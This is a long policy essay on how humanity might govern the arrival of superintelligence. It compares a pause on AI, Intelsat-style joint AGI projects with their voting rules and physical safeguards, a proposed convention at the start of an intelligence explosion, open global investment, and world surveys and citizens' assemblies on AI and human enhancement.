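Postponement appeals to people who want very different futures. According to Mowshowitz, Faggella welcomed "Pacing the Frontier" as a middle path between international tyranny and uncontrolled AI, although he hopes for a worthy successor to humanity. The OpenAI employee who worried about endless gates looks forward to a galaxy shared with many superintelligences. Soares would presumably reject both visions, at least for the foreseeable future, but he too wants more time. These people can work together on an agreement about pace without settling how to use the extra time. That is the main reason to think such an agreement is more achievable than one about direction.

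The proposals are not neutral, however. By requiring superintelligence to be controllable, the Statement on Superintelligence rules out a successor that runs its own affairs, however wise it might be. The MIRI path ends with the safe construction of superintelligence, and none of its six stages includes asking the public whether it wants superintelligence. A treaty on those lines could lead to the outcome Faggella favors, with better engineering, or to extremely powerful tools under human control, and whoever sat on the council at the time would choose between them.

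A pause would also change the order of other transitions. The draft defines AI broadly enough to include a human mind copied into software, and it leaves open a future ban on connectomics, the mapping of the brain's connections, which such copying would require. It puts no limits on genetic enhancement. If governments stopped AI for thirty years and left embryo editing to national law, the first people to surpass present-day humans might be children born during the pause.

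## A jointly owned project: Intelsat and the plans modelled on it

A treaty that postpones superintelligence does not settle who builds it afterwards. Several governments could own the project together. American consultants proposed a similar arrangement for atomic energy in 1946, but their Atomic Development Authority was never created. Governments did create Intelsat, an international organisation that from 1964 owned the satellites that carried telephone calls and television between continents. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) presents it as a promising model for building AGI.

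### Why the United States shared its lead

In April 1961, two days after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. One suggestion was a worldwide network of communications satellites, a technology in which the Americans were already ahead. Congress passed a law in 1962 to set up COMSAT, a private company that was to build the network with other countries "as expeditiously as practicable" (COMSAT, 1978).

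The United States could have built the network alone. It had the rockets and the best satellites, and COMSAT raised $200 million from investors and ordered its first satellite before any other government had signed an agreement. According to Forethought, allies put no substantial pressure on Washington to share. But the network's main purpose was to impress developing countries and keep them from turning to the Soviet Union, and a network that the Americans imposed would have impressed them less. Other countries also had to agree to host ground stations and to the use of radio frequencies, which were allocated by an international body where each country had one vote.

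The telephone company AT&T wanted to put satellites into medium-altitude orbits. Because satellites in these orbits move across the sky, the system would have needed more of them and much more expensive ground stations. It would have suited the busy routes between America and Europe but not poor countries. The government preferred geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator and can serve simple ground stations almost anywhere. However, AT&T's technology was more mature and would probably have produced an international service sooner.

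The United States gave up some speed to get the kind of network it wanted. This was a choice of direction, and it succeeded. However, the American government made that choice largely on its own, then used its position in Intelsat to get geostationary satellites adopted. Intelsat is therefore good evidence that a joint project can carry out a decision about direction, but weaker evidence that many countries can make such a decision together.

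### Shares and votes

The United States negotiated at first only with Western Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia. It kept the matter out of the United Nations because it feared that the Soviet Union would cause delays and that developing countries would insist on one vote per country. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology. They signed interim agreements in August 1964, two years after the American law.

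Each member's share of the votes depended on its expected use of the satellites, which the negotiators estimated from telephone traffic. They included long-distance domestic calls, so calls to Hawaii increased the American share. Forethought gives that share as 60.1 per cent, with a guaranteed minimum of 50.5. The first figure was probably 61, because new members could receive up to 17 per cent of the votes, with the founders' shares reduced proportionally, and a 17 per cent cut would have taken 60.1 below half.

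The United States could block any decision, but for fourteen kinds of important decision it needed another 12.5 per cent of the votes to get its way. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 per cent between them, so at least one European government had to agree. If a dispute over budgets, contracts, launches or the satellites themselves lasted more than 60 days, the requirement fell to 8.5 per cent, and the United States could override a European veto with the votes of those three countries. In practice the members took most decisions unanimously.

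Europe accepted these terms because they were temporary. Both sides expected the American lead to shrink, and the Europeans wanted to bargain again once it had. The second round of negotiations lasted from 1969 to 1971.

| | Interim agreements, 1964 | Definitive agreements, in force from 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| US share of the vote | About 60%, with a floor of 50.5% | At most 40%, whatever its use |
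| Manager of the system | COMSAT | Intelsat, after a transition lasting until 1979 |
| Separate regional systems | Forbidden | Possible, after a set procedure |
| Bodies with one vote per country | None | An Assembly of Parties |

By then the United States already had what it cared about most, because the satellites in orbit were geostationary. Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and reached every inhabited continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. It kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communication for more than a decade. The Soviet Union's rival network, Intersputnik, stayed small, and China joined Intelsat in 1977.

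Competition from regional satellites and fibre-optic cables eventually forced Intelsat to lower its prices in rich countries. Its rules against price discrimination required it to lower them in poor countries too, where it had few competitors. Rich governments had less and less reason to support this arrangement, especially after the Cold War, and the members privatised Intelsat in 2001. The Luxembourg company SES bought it in 2025. ITSO (2026) quotes SES's chief executive as saying that the deal would generate "significant value for our shareholders".

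ITSO, the remnant of the treaty organisation, is supposed to make sure that the private company still serves the public. In 2007 its members voted by more than two thirds to amend the treaty and protect their "Common Heritage" orbital positions, according to ITSO's *Report of the DG on the Amended Article XII(c)(ii)* (2026). But in its *DG Contribution to ToRs 1, 3 and 5* (2025), ITSO warned that it was "hamstrung" without adequate funding and hoped that SES, the company it supervises, would provide the money. Depending on SES for its budget would put it in a weak position as a regulator. If the owners of an AGI project promised to serve everyone, that promise might also lose its force once the profitable part was in private hands.

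### "Intelsat for AGI"

In *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2026) proposes that nine countries found an organisation, modelled on Intelsat, to build AGI and eventually superintelligence. Five of them (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence in the Five Eyes alliance. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. Like Intelsat, the organisation would hire one or more companies to do the work. It would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt.

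The shares would go to the following owners.

| Owner | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
| All countries "in good standing" | 10% |
| Governments and companies that buy in later | 23% |

Members would agree not to train frontier models outside the project. A draft treaty that Forethought published with the plan sets the limit at 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the upper limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty. A member could exceed the 10²⁷ limit with the organisation's approval, if inspectors could verify that the model would not learn to automate AI research. Countries that never joined but respected the same limit and did not attack members would receive part of the profits, access to some of the models and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries outside both groups would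 be shut out of all AI-related trade.

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could take them alone. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explains that other countries would have real influence over only a small number of decisions, to make the project acceptable to Washington and keep it from getting bogged down. These include:

- which company builds the AI
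- limits on the AI's constitution, the document that sets out how it should behave
- when to put a model into use, and when to release its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone who has them can run)
- who may join and which outsiders are in good standing
- amendments to the treaty, and its enforcement

The members would come closest to choosing a direction through the AI's constitution. They could use it to forbid the AI to be loyal to one country or person, for example, or to tell it to leave humans in charge. But they would not vote on whether to build superintelligence at all, because the plan assumes that the project will build it. The members would have to approve a safety policy for development by a two-thirds majority, and within that policy the United States could order each new training run by itself.

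### A vote under these rules

A major decision needs two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. Suppose the United States wants to put a new model into use. Britain, Australia, New Zealand and South Korea agree, while Canada, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands think it is too dangerous. Assume that the eight smaller founders each hold just under 1.9 per cent of the shares, that governments have bought all the shares on sale, and that every share carries a vote.

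The United States and its four supporters have 59.5 per cent of the votes and need another 7.2 points to pass the first test. If other governments with 10 per cent join them, they reach 69.5 per cent, but the motion still fails because only five founders have agreed. Any four founders can block the United States, however few shares they have.

The draft treaty does not require the founders' separate consent, only two thirds of the votes, so the same motion would pass under its text. The difference is larger than it looks, because the American share of the vote depends on which shares carry votes. Companies may buy shares but may not vote, and it is unclear whether the 10 per cent for countries in good standing would carry votes.

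| Shares that carry votes | US share of the vote | Two thirds without any ally? |
|---|---|---|
| The founders' 67% only | 78% | Yes |
| The founders' 67% and the reserved 10% | 68% | Yes |
| All of them | 52% | No |

The two-thirds rule restrains the United States only if other governments hold more than 26 per cent of the total voting shares. On the first day, when only the founders have shares, the other governments would hold 15 per cent. If companies then bought everything on offer, the United States could take every major decision alone for as long as the arrangement lasted. This is probably an oversight, since MacAskill wants "meaningful constraints" on American power, but it leaves the founders' consent rule as the main constraint on the United States, and the draft omits that rule.

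Even under the stricter rules, the other members can stop the United States from using a model, but they cannot pass anything without its votes. Enforcement is a major decision, so if the United States broke the treaty, it could block its own punishment, just as any permanent member of the UN Security Council can.

### Locks on the machines

Because votes could not restrain an American government that ignored them, MacAskill adds physical safeguards. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have switches that could shut down the data centres. He concedes that the United States might not accept this. In a milder version, each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy only those.

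The project would also encrypt the weights of its models and divide the key among the nine founders, so that six of them would have to cooperate to unlock a model. Cryptographers have known how to do this since 1979. Just as two points determine a straight line, six points determine a more complicated curve. Each founder would hold one point on such a curve, and the key would be the place where the curve crosses an axis. Any six founders could then calculate the key, but any five would learn nothing about it.

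The method protects a stored model well, but a model in use is harder to protect because the computers running it normally have to decrypt the weights, and half of those computers would be on American soil. The United States could seize that half after the allies had unlocked the model. The allies could then shut down the other half, but they would have lost the control over the model that they had joined the project to get.

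The plan's main provision against lock-in comes from Intelsat. The treaty would be interim, and members would have to agree on a permanent one within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, argue that people will design better institutions later, with more time and the help of advanced AI. Until the permanent treaty is agreed, votes would not be allocated by population. They point out that a country might otherwise gain power by creating millions of digital citizens, or by having robots raise children from artificial wombs.

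The deadline is probably too late. The draft counts AGI as achieved only when AI can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people, and superintelligence might follow within months. In that case, the most important choices would be made under the interim rules. The United States accepted a smaller share of Intelsat partly because other countries were catching up. An American government that had just built AGI might be further ahead than ever, and it could veto any new treaty that reduced its power. Forethought acknowledges that growing dominance would make the United States less willing to give up later influence in exchange for early control.

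### A convention at the threshold

Forethought has also proposed a meeting with a much wider agenda, which bears more directly on what should come after present-day humanity. It would take place at the start of an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI speeds up technological development, including the development of AI itself, about as dramatically as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. Experts would define the starting point in advance, guided by tests of AI systems, investment figures and economic statistics, and a panel would decide when the world had reached it.

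The meeting must come before AI is seriously dangerous and before one country is so far ahead that it can ignore the others. But it must come late enough for politicians to believe that something extraordinary is about to happen, and for the delegates to have good AI advisers.

The United States would promise to pause frontier development for one month when the panel gave the signal, and would host the convention during that month. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused as well and did not steal models or commit other aggressive acts. Forethought mentions China and some European countries as the most important guests. Countries with no frontier AI to pause, such as Kenya or Peru, could presumably attend too. Guests would only provide "input", and the United States would probably still have the last word.

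The delegates would draft several treaties at once. Some would cover familiar subjects, such as limits on AI development, spending on safety and new weapons of mass destruction. Others would deal with the world after the explosion:

- what rights digital beings should have, and what kinds of AI people may create
- whether many people or only a few should have access to superintelligence
- how ordinary people could keep political and economic power once nobody needs their labour, including as soldiers and police
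- who may claim resources in space and the oceans

No other official meeting, existing or planned, has an agenda like this. If the delegates settled what kinds of mind people may create and what rights those minds have, they would largely decide whether humanity has successors and how it lives with them. They could do this without first agreeing on an ideal future, which Faggella's plan requires. Genetic enhancement is not on the list, but the delegates could add it, since the convention is also meant to deal with subjects nobody has thought of yet.

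A month is very short for all this. The conference that completed the UN Charter in 1945 took two months even though it started from a draft, and the second round of Intelsat negotiations took more than two years. Forethought replies that most of the drafting would happen beforehand, as it often does with national constitutions, and that the delegates could extend the pause. They could also postpone irreversible steps by treaty, for example by temporarily banning claims to resources in space.

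The leading country might not stop, but Forethought argues that a pause would make rivals less likely to steal American models, cut off essential equipment or attack. Presidents and prime ministers might also want a pause for personal reasons, because they hold power now and cannot know whether they would hold it in the next order. AI researchers could add pressure by agreeing not to work unless the government kept its promise. The plan requires a lead of well over a month. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimates that the United States is about six months ahead of China, which would be enough.

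One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum raised a different problem. The explosion might never come, or the panel might announce it too early. Governments that don't believe in it might promise generously because they never expect to have to keep their promises, and might then break them on the day of the announcement. The timing would also be very political, since a country that was behind would want the announcement early. Nobody has appointed a panel, but the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, with its warning about automated AI research, would already have given one a difficult decision.

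### A laboratory or a share issue

Many people who want a joint project think first of CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments founded in 1954. Each member has one vote in its council, and richer countries pay more. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, and a worldwide cap on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI. The cap is important because a joint laboratory does not by itself stop companies and governments from running their own.

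One vote per country would make a laboratory fairer to small states than Intelsat for AGI, but much less attractive to the United States. A laboratory that copied CERN's membership would also have to be more secretive than CERN, whose founding convention rules out military work and requires it to make its results public. That openness is sensible in particle physics but could be disastrous if it revealed a method of building superintelligence.

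Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, instead suggests that private companies develop AGI under government regulation, while people, pension funds and governments around the world buy shares in them on the stock market. Foreign governments could then share in the profits and vote on the companies' policies. The home government would promise not to nationalise the companies or force out their foreign owners, and the companies might place some data centres abroad to make a seizure less tempting.

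Bostrom claims that this would be fairer than an American government project, which would leave out 95.8 per cent of the world's population. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, where everyone has the same, to almost 1, where one person has everything. World share ownership is very unequal, at roughly 0.90 to 0.92, but a project that belonged equally to all Americans and to nobody else would be slightly more unequal, at 0.96.

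The comparison works better for sharing profits than for sharing control. Bostrom's example has three classes of shares, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each, and the 1,000-vote shares could go to founders. If founders held 1 per cent of all shares, all in the top class, and the public held the rest in the lowest class, the founders would have 91 per cent of the votes. Foreign shareholders would get rich if the company succeeded, but they would have almost no say in what it built. Bostrom stresses that the numbers are illustrative, and a company could choose fairer ones.

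| | Intelsat for AGI | CERN-style laboratory | Open global investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Governments, mostly the American one | Governments | Shareholders, company leaders and the home government |
| Votes | By investment | One per country | By number and class of shares |
| Source of money | Mostly governments | Governments | Mostly private investors |
| Time to set up | Years | Years | Months |

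The time estimates come from a page on LessWrong, *open global investment comparisons and critique*, which relies partly on its authors' judgement. The page also collects objections to Bostrom's idea. One is that the United States might not keep a promise to leave such a valuable company alone. Bostrom answers that investors still trust the United States enough to buy its bonds. The researcher Wei Dai objects that the scheme would make people rich for increasing the risk of extinction. Bostrom replies that governments do not tax people for creating that risk now, and that he prefers moral criticism to punishing them financially afterwards. This reply is rather weak, since moral criticism has not slowed the companies much.

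Open global investment is the easiest of these schemes to adopt because it is close to what already happens, but for the same reason it would do little to change the current direction. Shareholders mostly buy shares to make money, and nobody would ask them whether humans should have successors. Bostrom offers the model for the period before superintelligence and writes that he does not have a "very high level of conviction" in it.

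### China and the spies

Under MacAskill's proposal, China could buy shares in Intelsat for AGI but could not be a founder, because he assumes that the United States would refuse. He also excludes Taiwan as a founder, although it makes the most advanced chips, in the hope of making Beijing more willing to join. Taiwan could invest under the name Chinese Taipei, which it uses in some international organisations.

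China seems to have little reason to accept. Even if it bought all the shares on sale, it would have only 23 per cent of the votes and no place among the founders, and it would have to stop training its own best models. The Soviet Union turned down a similar offer in 1946. MacAskill hopes that profits, access to models and promises about sovereignty would at least keep outsiders from doing anything desperate. But outsiders could not check on the organisation making the promises, and its technology might let it break them safely.

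Forethought recognises that including China could reduce the pressure to race and the danger of war. A project without China would combine only the rivals on the democratic side. That would give them a larger lead and more time for precautions, but it might also convince Beijing that the alliance was meant to subdue it.

More partners also mean more people who could leak secrets. Klaus Fuchs, the most damaging Soviet spy at Los Alamos, arrived with the British scientists whom the Americans had invited to help build the bomb. Intelsat gave its members free access to inventions and technical data, but an AGI project would have to keep much of its knowledge from most of its members. MacAskill proposes starting with countries that already share secrets and giving later members less access. Bostrom considers the problem especially serious for a laboratory that hires from nearly 200 countries.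 Limiting membership makes a project safer from spies, but it also gives the excluded countries more reason to spy on it.

### A world government by accident

MacAskill and Hadshar, who support a jointly owned project, warn that the first successful AGI project could turn into a world government without anyone having planned it. Whoever builds AGI must decide whom it obeys, and the obvious choice is the project's governing board. If the AGI quickly improves itself into a superintelligence, the board might soon be able to automate nearly the whole economy, build an army of machines, disarm every other country without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from catching up. Whether to share this power would be up to the board.

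MacAskill and Hadshar do not claim that this is certain, since it would take an intelligence explosion that was fast, long and concentrated in one place, and rivals might still use threats to get a share. A private company is the least likely to end up ruling the world, because its government could take it over first. They conclude that if the danger is real, it is better for several democracies to run the project than for one government or company.

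They illustrate this with a simple model. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the leader of a democracy wants to become a dictator. If one leader controls the project, the risk is 20 per cent, but if four leaders would all have to join the plot, it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.16 per cent.

The calculation treats the four leaders as independent, although authoritarian movements often spread from country to country, as they did in Europe between the wars. It also fits Intelsat for AGI poorly, because the United States would have a majority for ordinary decisions and half of the computers on its territory. An American president with such ambitions might not need the other leaders. In the worst case, the plan's safety depends on whether the switches and divided keys work.

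Their defence of limiting the project to democracies is also open to question. They argue that going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people multiplies the number of voices by a hundred million, while including all eight billion multiplies it by only another eighty, so they think most of the gain in moral diversity comes with the first step. They also cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the army would be good, compared with 31 per cent in the likely member states.

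The survey is a fair reason to worry about a global vote on how power should work. But the number of people represented is a poor measure of diversity. The nine founding countries have about 760 million inhabitants, 9 per cent of humanity, and none has a Muslim or Hindu majority. If the project decided what kinds of beings should exist after us, no founder would represent some whole traditions of thought about human nature. MacAskill calls the membership "unrepresentative and unjust", and defends it only as perhaps the best the United States would accept.

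### Whether there is time

Intelsat took two years to get from the American law to the first agreement and another five to cover the globe. The AGI project would have to move faster, with more at stake and with private companies that already own the technology. Forethought advises copying what made Intelsat quick by negotiating with a few allies and leaving the hardest questions for a second treaty. It also notes that America's allies are in a stronger position now than in 1964, because only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. This could get them better terms but also slow the bargaining.

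The plan's prospects in Washington are currently poor. MacAskill expects such a project to become likely only after a sudden change in political opinion, and he calls his specific proposals "almost certainly off-base". He has also become less sure that it would be good. He now thinks that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone may be milder than he had expected, and that companies may learn to control their AI for ordinary commercial reasons. Forethought does not plan to continue most of this work.

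It published the drafts anyway, so that they would be available if governments suddenly wanted them.

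## Asking the world's public what future it wants

Governments or shareholders would decide what a jointly owned AGI project builds, and nobody would ask the public whether humanity should have successors. Other proposals give the public a larger role. Faggella wants people everywhere to help draw his map of futures, and the Statement on Superintelligence makes strong public support a condition for lifting its proposed ban. Researchers have questioned people in many countries through polls, an online game and two experiments in organised discussion. Hardly any of these studies asked what should come after present-day humanity, so most of the evidence comes from related subjects, such as gene editing and how much people would let AI decide.

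### Forty million decisions about car crashes

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), the biggest study of how moral opinion varies around the world, used an online game about a self-driving car whose brakes had failed. In one scene, the car could drive on and kill three elderly people who were crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill its three passengers (a man, a woman and a boy). The scenes varied nine things, including the number, age, sex and social status of the victims. People in 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million choices.

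Overall, players most strongly preferred to save humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. When choosing between a younger and an older person, they saved the younger about three times out of four, a gap of 49 percentage points. Among the nearly half a million players who also answered questions about themselves, men and women, rich and poor, and religious and secular players had the same preference on each of the nine points, though not equally strongly.

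The researchers then scored each of the 130 countries with at least 100 players on each point and grouped those with similar scores into three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, and the Eastern one includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern one consists of Latin America along with France and some places under French influence. Players in the East were much less inclined to favour the young, and those in the South cared less about saving humans before pets. But the scores measured how far each country was from the average, so two clusters could have very different scores but still favour the same side. All three had an equally strong preference for saving people who obeyed the law, and an equally weak one for saving pedestrians over passengers.

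The players were volunteers with an internet connection and probably an interest in driverless cars, and Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the results as the final word. The game was also artificial, because players knew everyone's age and fate for certain. The psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray found a worse problem in 2020. When they let people choose to treat both sides equally, most did, whatever the victims' age, sex or status. Much of the apparent worldwide wish to save the young therefore arose because the game gave players no way to say that age shouldn't matter. A poll that made people choose between Faggella's three destinations for humanity could produce an equally false consensus unless it also offered "none of these" or "not yet" as an answer.

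### Cleverer babies and cleverer machines

The Pew Research Center polled representative samples of adults in 20 countries and territories in 2019 and 2020. In the median country, 70 per cent thought it appropriate to change a baby's genes to treat a serious disease present at birth, and 60 per cent to reduce the risk of disease later in life. Only 14 per cent thought it appropriate to do so to make the baby more intelligent. India was the main exception, with 64 per cent in favour. Pew did not poll in China or Africa, where more than a third of humanity lives.

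George Gaskell and colleagues had found a similar preference for treatment over enhancement in 2017, among more than 11,000 people in Europe and the United States. They told each person only one of four stories, which involved either an adult or an unborn child, and either treating a disease or improving a healthy person. The result is more convincing because nobody could adjust one answer to match another, but the survey covered only rich countries.

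Polls on superintelligence are mostly American. The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 adults for *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), just before it published its Statement. It found that 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, while 5 per cent supported unregulated development. According to Hardin, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He thereby counted everybody who did not support unregulated development, including anyone who was unsure, as an opponent of the race.

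The AI Policy Institute polled 1,007 likely American voters in June 2026 for its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026). A majority preferred measures to make AI safe over both an outright ban and no rules. The two polls are compatible if many Americans want developers to wait but don't like the idea of a ban. Both organisations have their own views about AI policy, and the results depend on which options they offered. However, the AI Policy Institute did test whether its results held when the wording changed.

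The questions in international polls are vaguer. In 2025 Pew asked people in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI made them more concerned or more excited. Half of Americans and Italians were mainly concerned, compared with 16 per cent of South Koreans. The firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and GZERO Media (2026) reports that just over a third ranked AI among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. These figures measure worry, but of two equally worried people, one may want to stop AI and the other may want their own country to build it first. Neither survey covered China.

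### A hundred people chosen by lottery

People answer polls before they have thought much about the subject. In 2021 a coalition of organisations tried a slower method, the Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis.

1. On 24 June the organisers drew 100 points on the globe by lottery. According to Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly*, they used a NASA database of population density, which made crowded places more likely to come up.
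2. They found a community organisation near each point, and it recruited candidates from the area.
3. They chose 100 members who together resembled the world's population in age, sex, education and opinions on climate change. Democracy International's *Global Assembly* reports that 60 came from Asia and 17 from Africa, and that 70 earned ten dollars a day or less. All received payment.
4. A committee of nine experts checked the briefing material. The community organisations translated it and adapted it to local conditions, provided computers and internet access, and arranged live interpreting.
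5. Members met online for 68 hours over 11 weeks. They heard experts and talked in groups of four to six, each with a facilitator and a notetaker. Editors then combined the groups' conclusions for all the members to assess.

Their declaration called on governments and people to keep global warming to 1.5 degrees, and members read it out at the UN climate conference in Glasgow on 1 November, as Mehr Demokratie's *Global Assembly demands climate action* reports. They also wanted ecocide, meaning severe damage to the environment, to become a crime. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had praised the project, but no government had promised to act on its conclusions. The members kept meeting for five weeks after the conference ended on 13 November.

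The Carnegie Endowment (2023) describes three aims: to get institutions to act, to support action by citizens, and to demonstrate a new model of governance. The Assembly did best on the third. Curato, Chalaye and colleagues (2023), in *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*, found that it began to establish itself in climate politics and had practical effects on its members' lives. They also found that some members thought they were there to learn rather than argue and decide. English was the common language, which disadvantaged everyone who relied on an interpreter, and some members took part from war zones or over poor connections. Curato had chaired one of the Assembly's advisory committees, so the evaluation is not wholly independent, but it reports these failings openly.

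For a decision about humanity's future, the most worrying finding is that people with very different backgrounds expressed a rather narrow range of views and hardly challenged mainstream thinking on sustainability. The briefing may have contributed to this, as may the question, which asked how humanity could address the crisis fairly and effectively and so presupposed that there was a crisis. That assumption was reasonable for climate change, but asking an assembly how to manage the transition beyond humanity fairly would presuppose that there should be one.

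A random group of 100 people can also miss minority views. If 1 per cent of humanity holds a view, there is a 37 per cent chance that nobody in the group does. Faggella's position could easily go unrepresented, as could that of a small religious community that forbids any alteration of the body. The organisers hope to draw 1,000 points in future, which would nearly eliminate this problem but require ten times as many interpreters.

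### A thousand people for half an hour

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a nonprofit, runs larger consultations called Global Dialogues, with about 1,000 people in each round and much less time for each of them. *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development* (Banks, 2025) explains the method on behalf of Prolific, the company that finds the participants. Each region gets a quota in proportion to its population, so if 8.5 per cent of humanity lives in Southeast Asia, 8.5 per cent of the sample should too. Translators and software put the questions into seven languages. Participants spend about 30 minutes online, writing answers in their own language and voting on other people's answers, which the platform translates as they appear. They can't vote on every answer in that time, so an algorithm estimates how they would have voted on the rest.

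The two latest rounds asked about AI taking over human roles. In the eighth, 1,041 people in 64 countries imagined that AI did most of the work. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* (2026), 52 per cent preferred a society that guarantees everyone a job and 39 per cent one that guarantees everyone an income. The job guarantee led clearly in Africa, Asia, Europe and South America, but only by 47 to 41 per cent in North America. People in sub-Saharan Africa were the most hopeful, with 80 per cent expecting AI's benefits to reach their region.

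The ninth round, published in August 2026, comes closer to the subject of successor AI. It asked 1,103 people in 69 countries how much they would hand over to a machine, and Collective Intelligence Project's *People want to expand their democratic agency* (2026) gives these answers:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Would most like AI to explain community issues while people decide | 49.7% |
| Would most like another person to decide community matters for them | 8.4% |
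| Would most like an AI to decide community matters for them | 3.7% |
| AI should never set a criminal sentence, even if it decides more accurately | 70.6% |
| AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under, even if it decides more accurately | 65.8% |
| AI could make better decisions for me than my elected representatives | 36.6% |

The fifth row is probably the best evidence so far of what the public thinks of Faggella's worthy successor, which would deserve to rule because it was wiser than people. Two thirds of participants rejected a much weaker version of this idea. One popular explanation, which at least 45 per cent of every group agreed with, was that humans should decide because they are the ones affected. This argument is based on people's stake in the outcome, so better AI would not defeat it. The argument would be weaker if the AI were also affected.

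These participants are not typical of humanity. Two thirds are under 35, and all of them have a reliable internet connection. Hadfield (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, measured the problem for the first seven rounds, though he works for CIP himself. If *p* is a group's share of the sample and *q* its share of the world's population, the index is

index = 1 − ½ × (the sum of |*p* − *q*| over all groups)

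In a world of two equally large countries, a sample with 70 per cent from one and 30 per cent from the other would score 1 − ½ × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.8. The Dialogues score 0.99 for gender and 0.60 for country. When Hadfield divides people by country, gender and age together, the score falls to 0.34. Even a well-chosen sample of 1,000 could score only about 0.79, because there are 2,699 such groups. The World Values Survey, the best-known study of its kind, scores only 0.20 because it covers fewer countries, although its far larger sample makes up for this.

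Statisticians can correct a lopsided sample by giving more weight to people from underrepresented groups, but a few individuals then have a large influence on the result. Hadfield calculates that after this correction an average round is only as precise as a random sample of 189 people, with a margin of error of about 7 points instead of 3. If the eighth round was no better, the margin on the 13-point lead for guaranteed jobs is also about 13 points, and CIP was too confident when it wrote that this "was not a close call". The two-thirds majority against AI deciding everyone's rules is too large for this margin to overturn, but the absence of people who are offline could still bias it.

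*Global Dialogues*, by the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute were partners in an earlier series of assemblies in 2023 and 2024 and promised to take public views into account. The effects have been small. After one exercise with about 1,000 Americans, Anthropic added a principle about respecting disabled people to the constitution of its AI, Claude. In October 2026 CIP published a test of how AI systems handle free expression, which it built with 2,200 people in the United States, Britain and India. No company has let the public decide through such an exercise whether to build a more powerful system.

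Governments have not asked the world's public what future it wants either. Connected by Data's *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) proposes adding a "Citizens' Track" to the UN's annual Dialogue and having the UN's scientific panel look for gaps in what is known about public attitudes. This would cost little, and although the panel is not allowed to prescribe policy, it can report what people say they want.

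### Different answers, different values

Different answers to these surveys don't always reflect different values, because people's answers also depend on the conditions they live in. Moral Machine players from poor countries with weak institutions were more forgiving of people who crossed the road illegally. Awad and colleagues suggest that these players were used to seeing people break rules without punishment. If so, they may object to recklessness as much as other players do, but not consider it reckless to cross against a signal that nobody waits for. Similarly, Indian parents may be more accepting of changing a baby's genes to make it more intelligent because competition for good universities is fierce. Pew's figures can't establish whether this is the reason or whether these parents have a different idea of what a human being is.

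Agreement can be just as misleading. In the eighth Global Dialogue, people in most regions preferred guaranteed jobs to a guaranteed income, but their reasons differed greatly. Three quarters of Indonesians agreed that a guaranteed income would breed laziness and decadence, compared with 10 per cent of Buddhists. These groups are very small (a sample of this size should contain only about 36 Indonesians), but a difference of 65 points is hard to attribute to chance. If a trial showed that people with a guaranteed income stayed busy, those who feared laziness might come to support it, while those who see work as part of their identity would not. Countries that banned enhancement for different reasons could likewise come to disagree as soon as someone showed that it was safe.

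People's answers also change with the question. When asked what their community should get if AI took many jobs, 57 per cent chose free public services and 10 per cent chose cash. When asked how a global AI fund should deliver its help, 67 per cent chose cash and 9 per cent chose government grants or better services. CIP suspects that people want public services but don't trust governments to run them, which is plausible, given that 56 per cent distrust their own government. Either question alone would have wrongly suggested a clear global preference. Whether people's basic values would eventually converge is a question for philosophers, and no survey so far has come close to addressing it.

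### Whose majority

Even a clear majority can depend on whether one counts countries or people. Pew's figure of 14 per cent support for making babies more intelligent is the median of the 20 places it surveyed, which gives Singapore as much weight as India. India has about half the combined population of those places, so if support is 64 per cent there and averages 14 per cent elsewhere, 39 per cent of all these people are in favour. The United Nations counts countries, while a global referendum would count people, so the choice between them could decide the outcome.

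Majorities have authority in a democracy partly because the losers can win a later vote. If 64 per cent of humanity voted for a successor AI, the other 36 per cent might never get another vote. Opponents of the AI could therefore reasonably ask for more than a simple majority. Its supporters could reply that a high threshold lets a minority keep everyone mortal and limited for ever. But a pause is easier to undo than a handover of control, which favours requiring a larger majority for irreversible steps than for postponing them.

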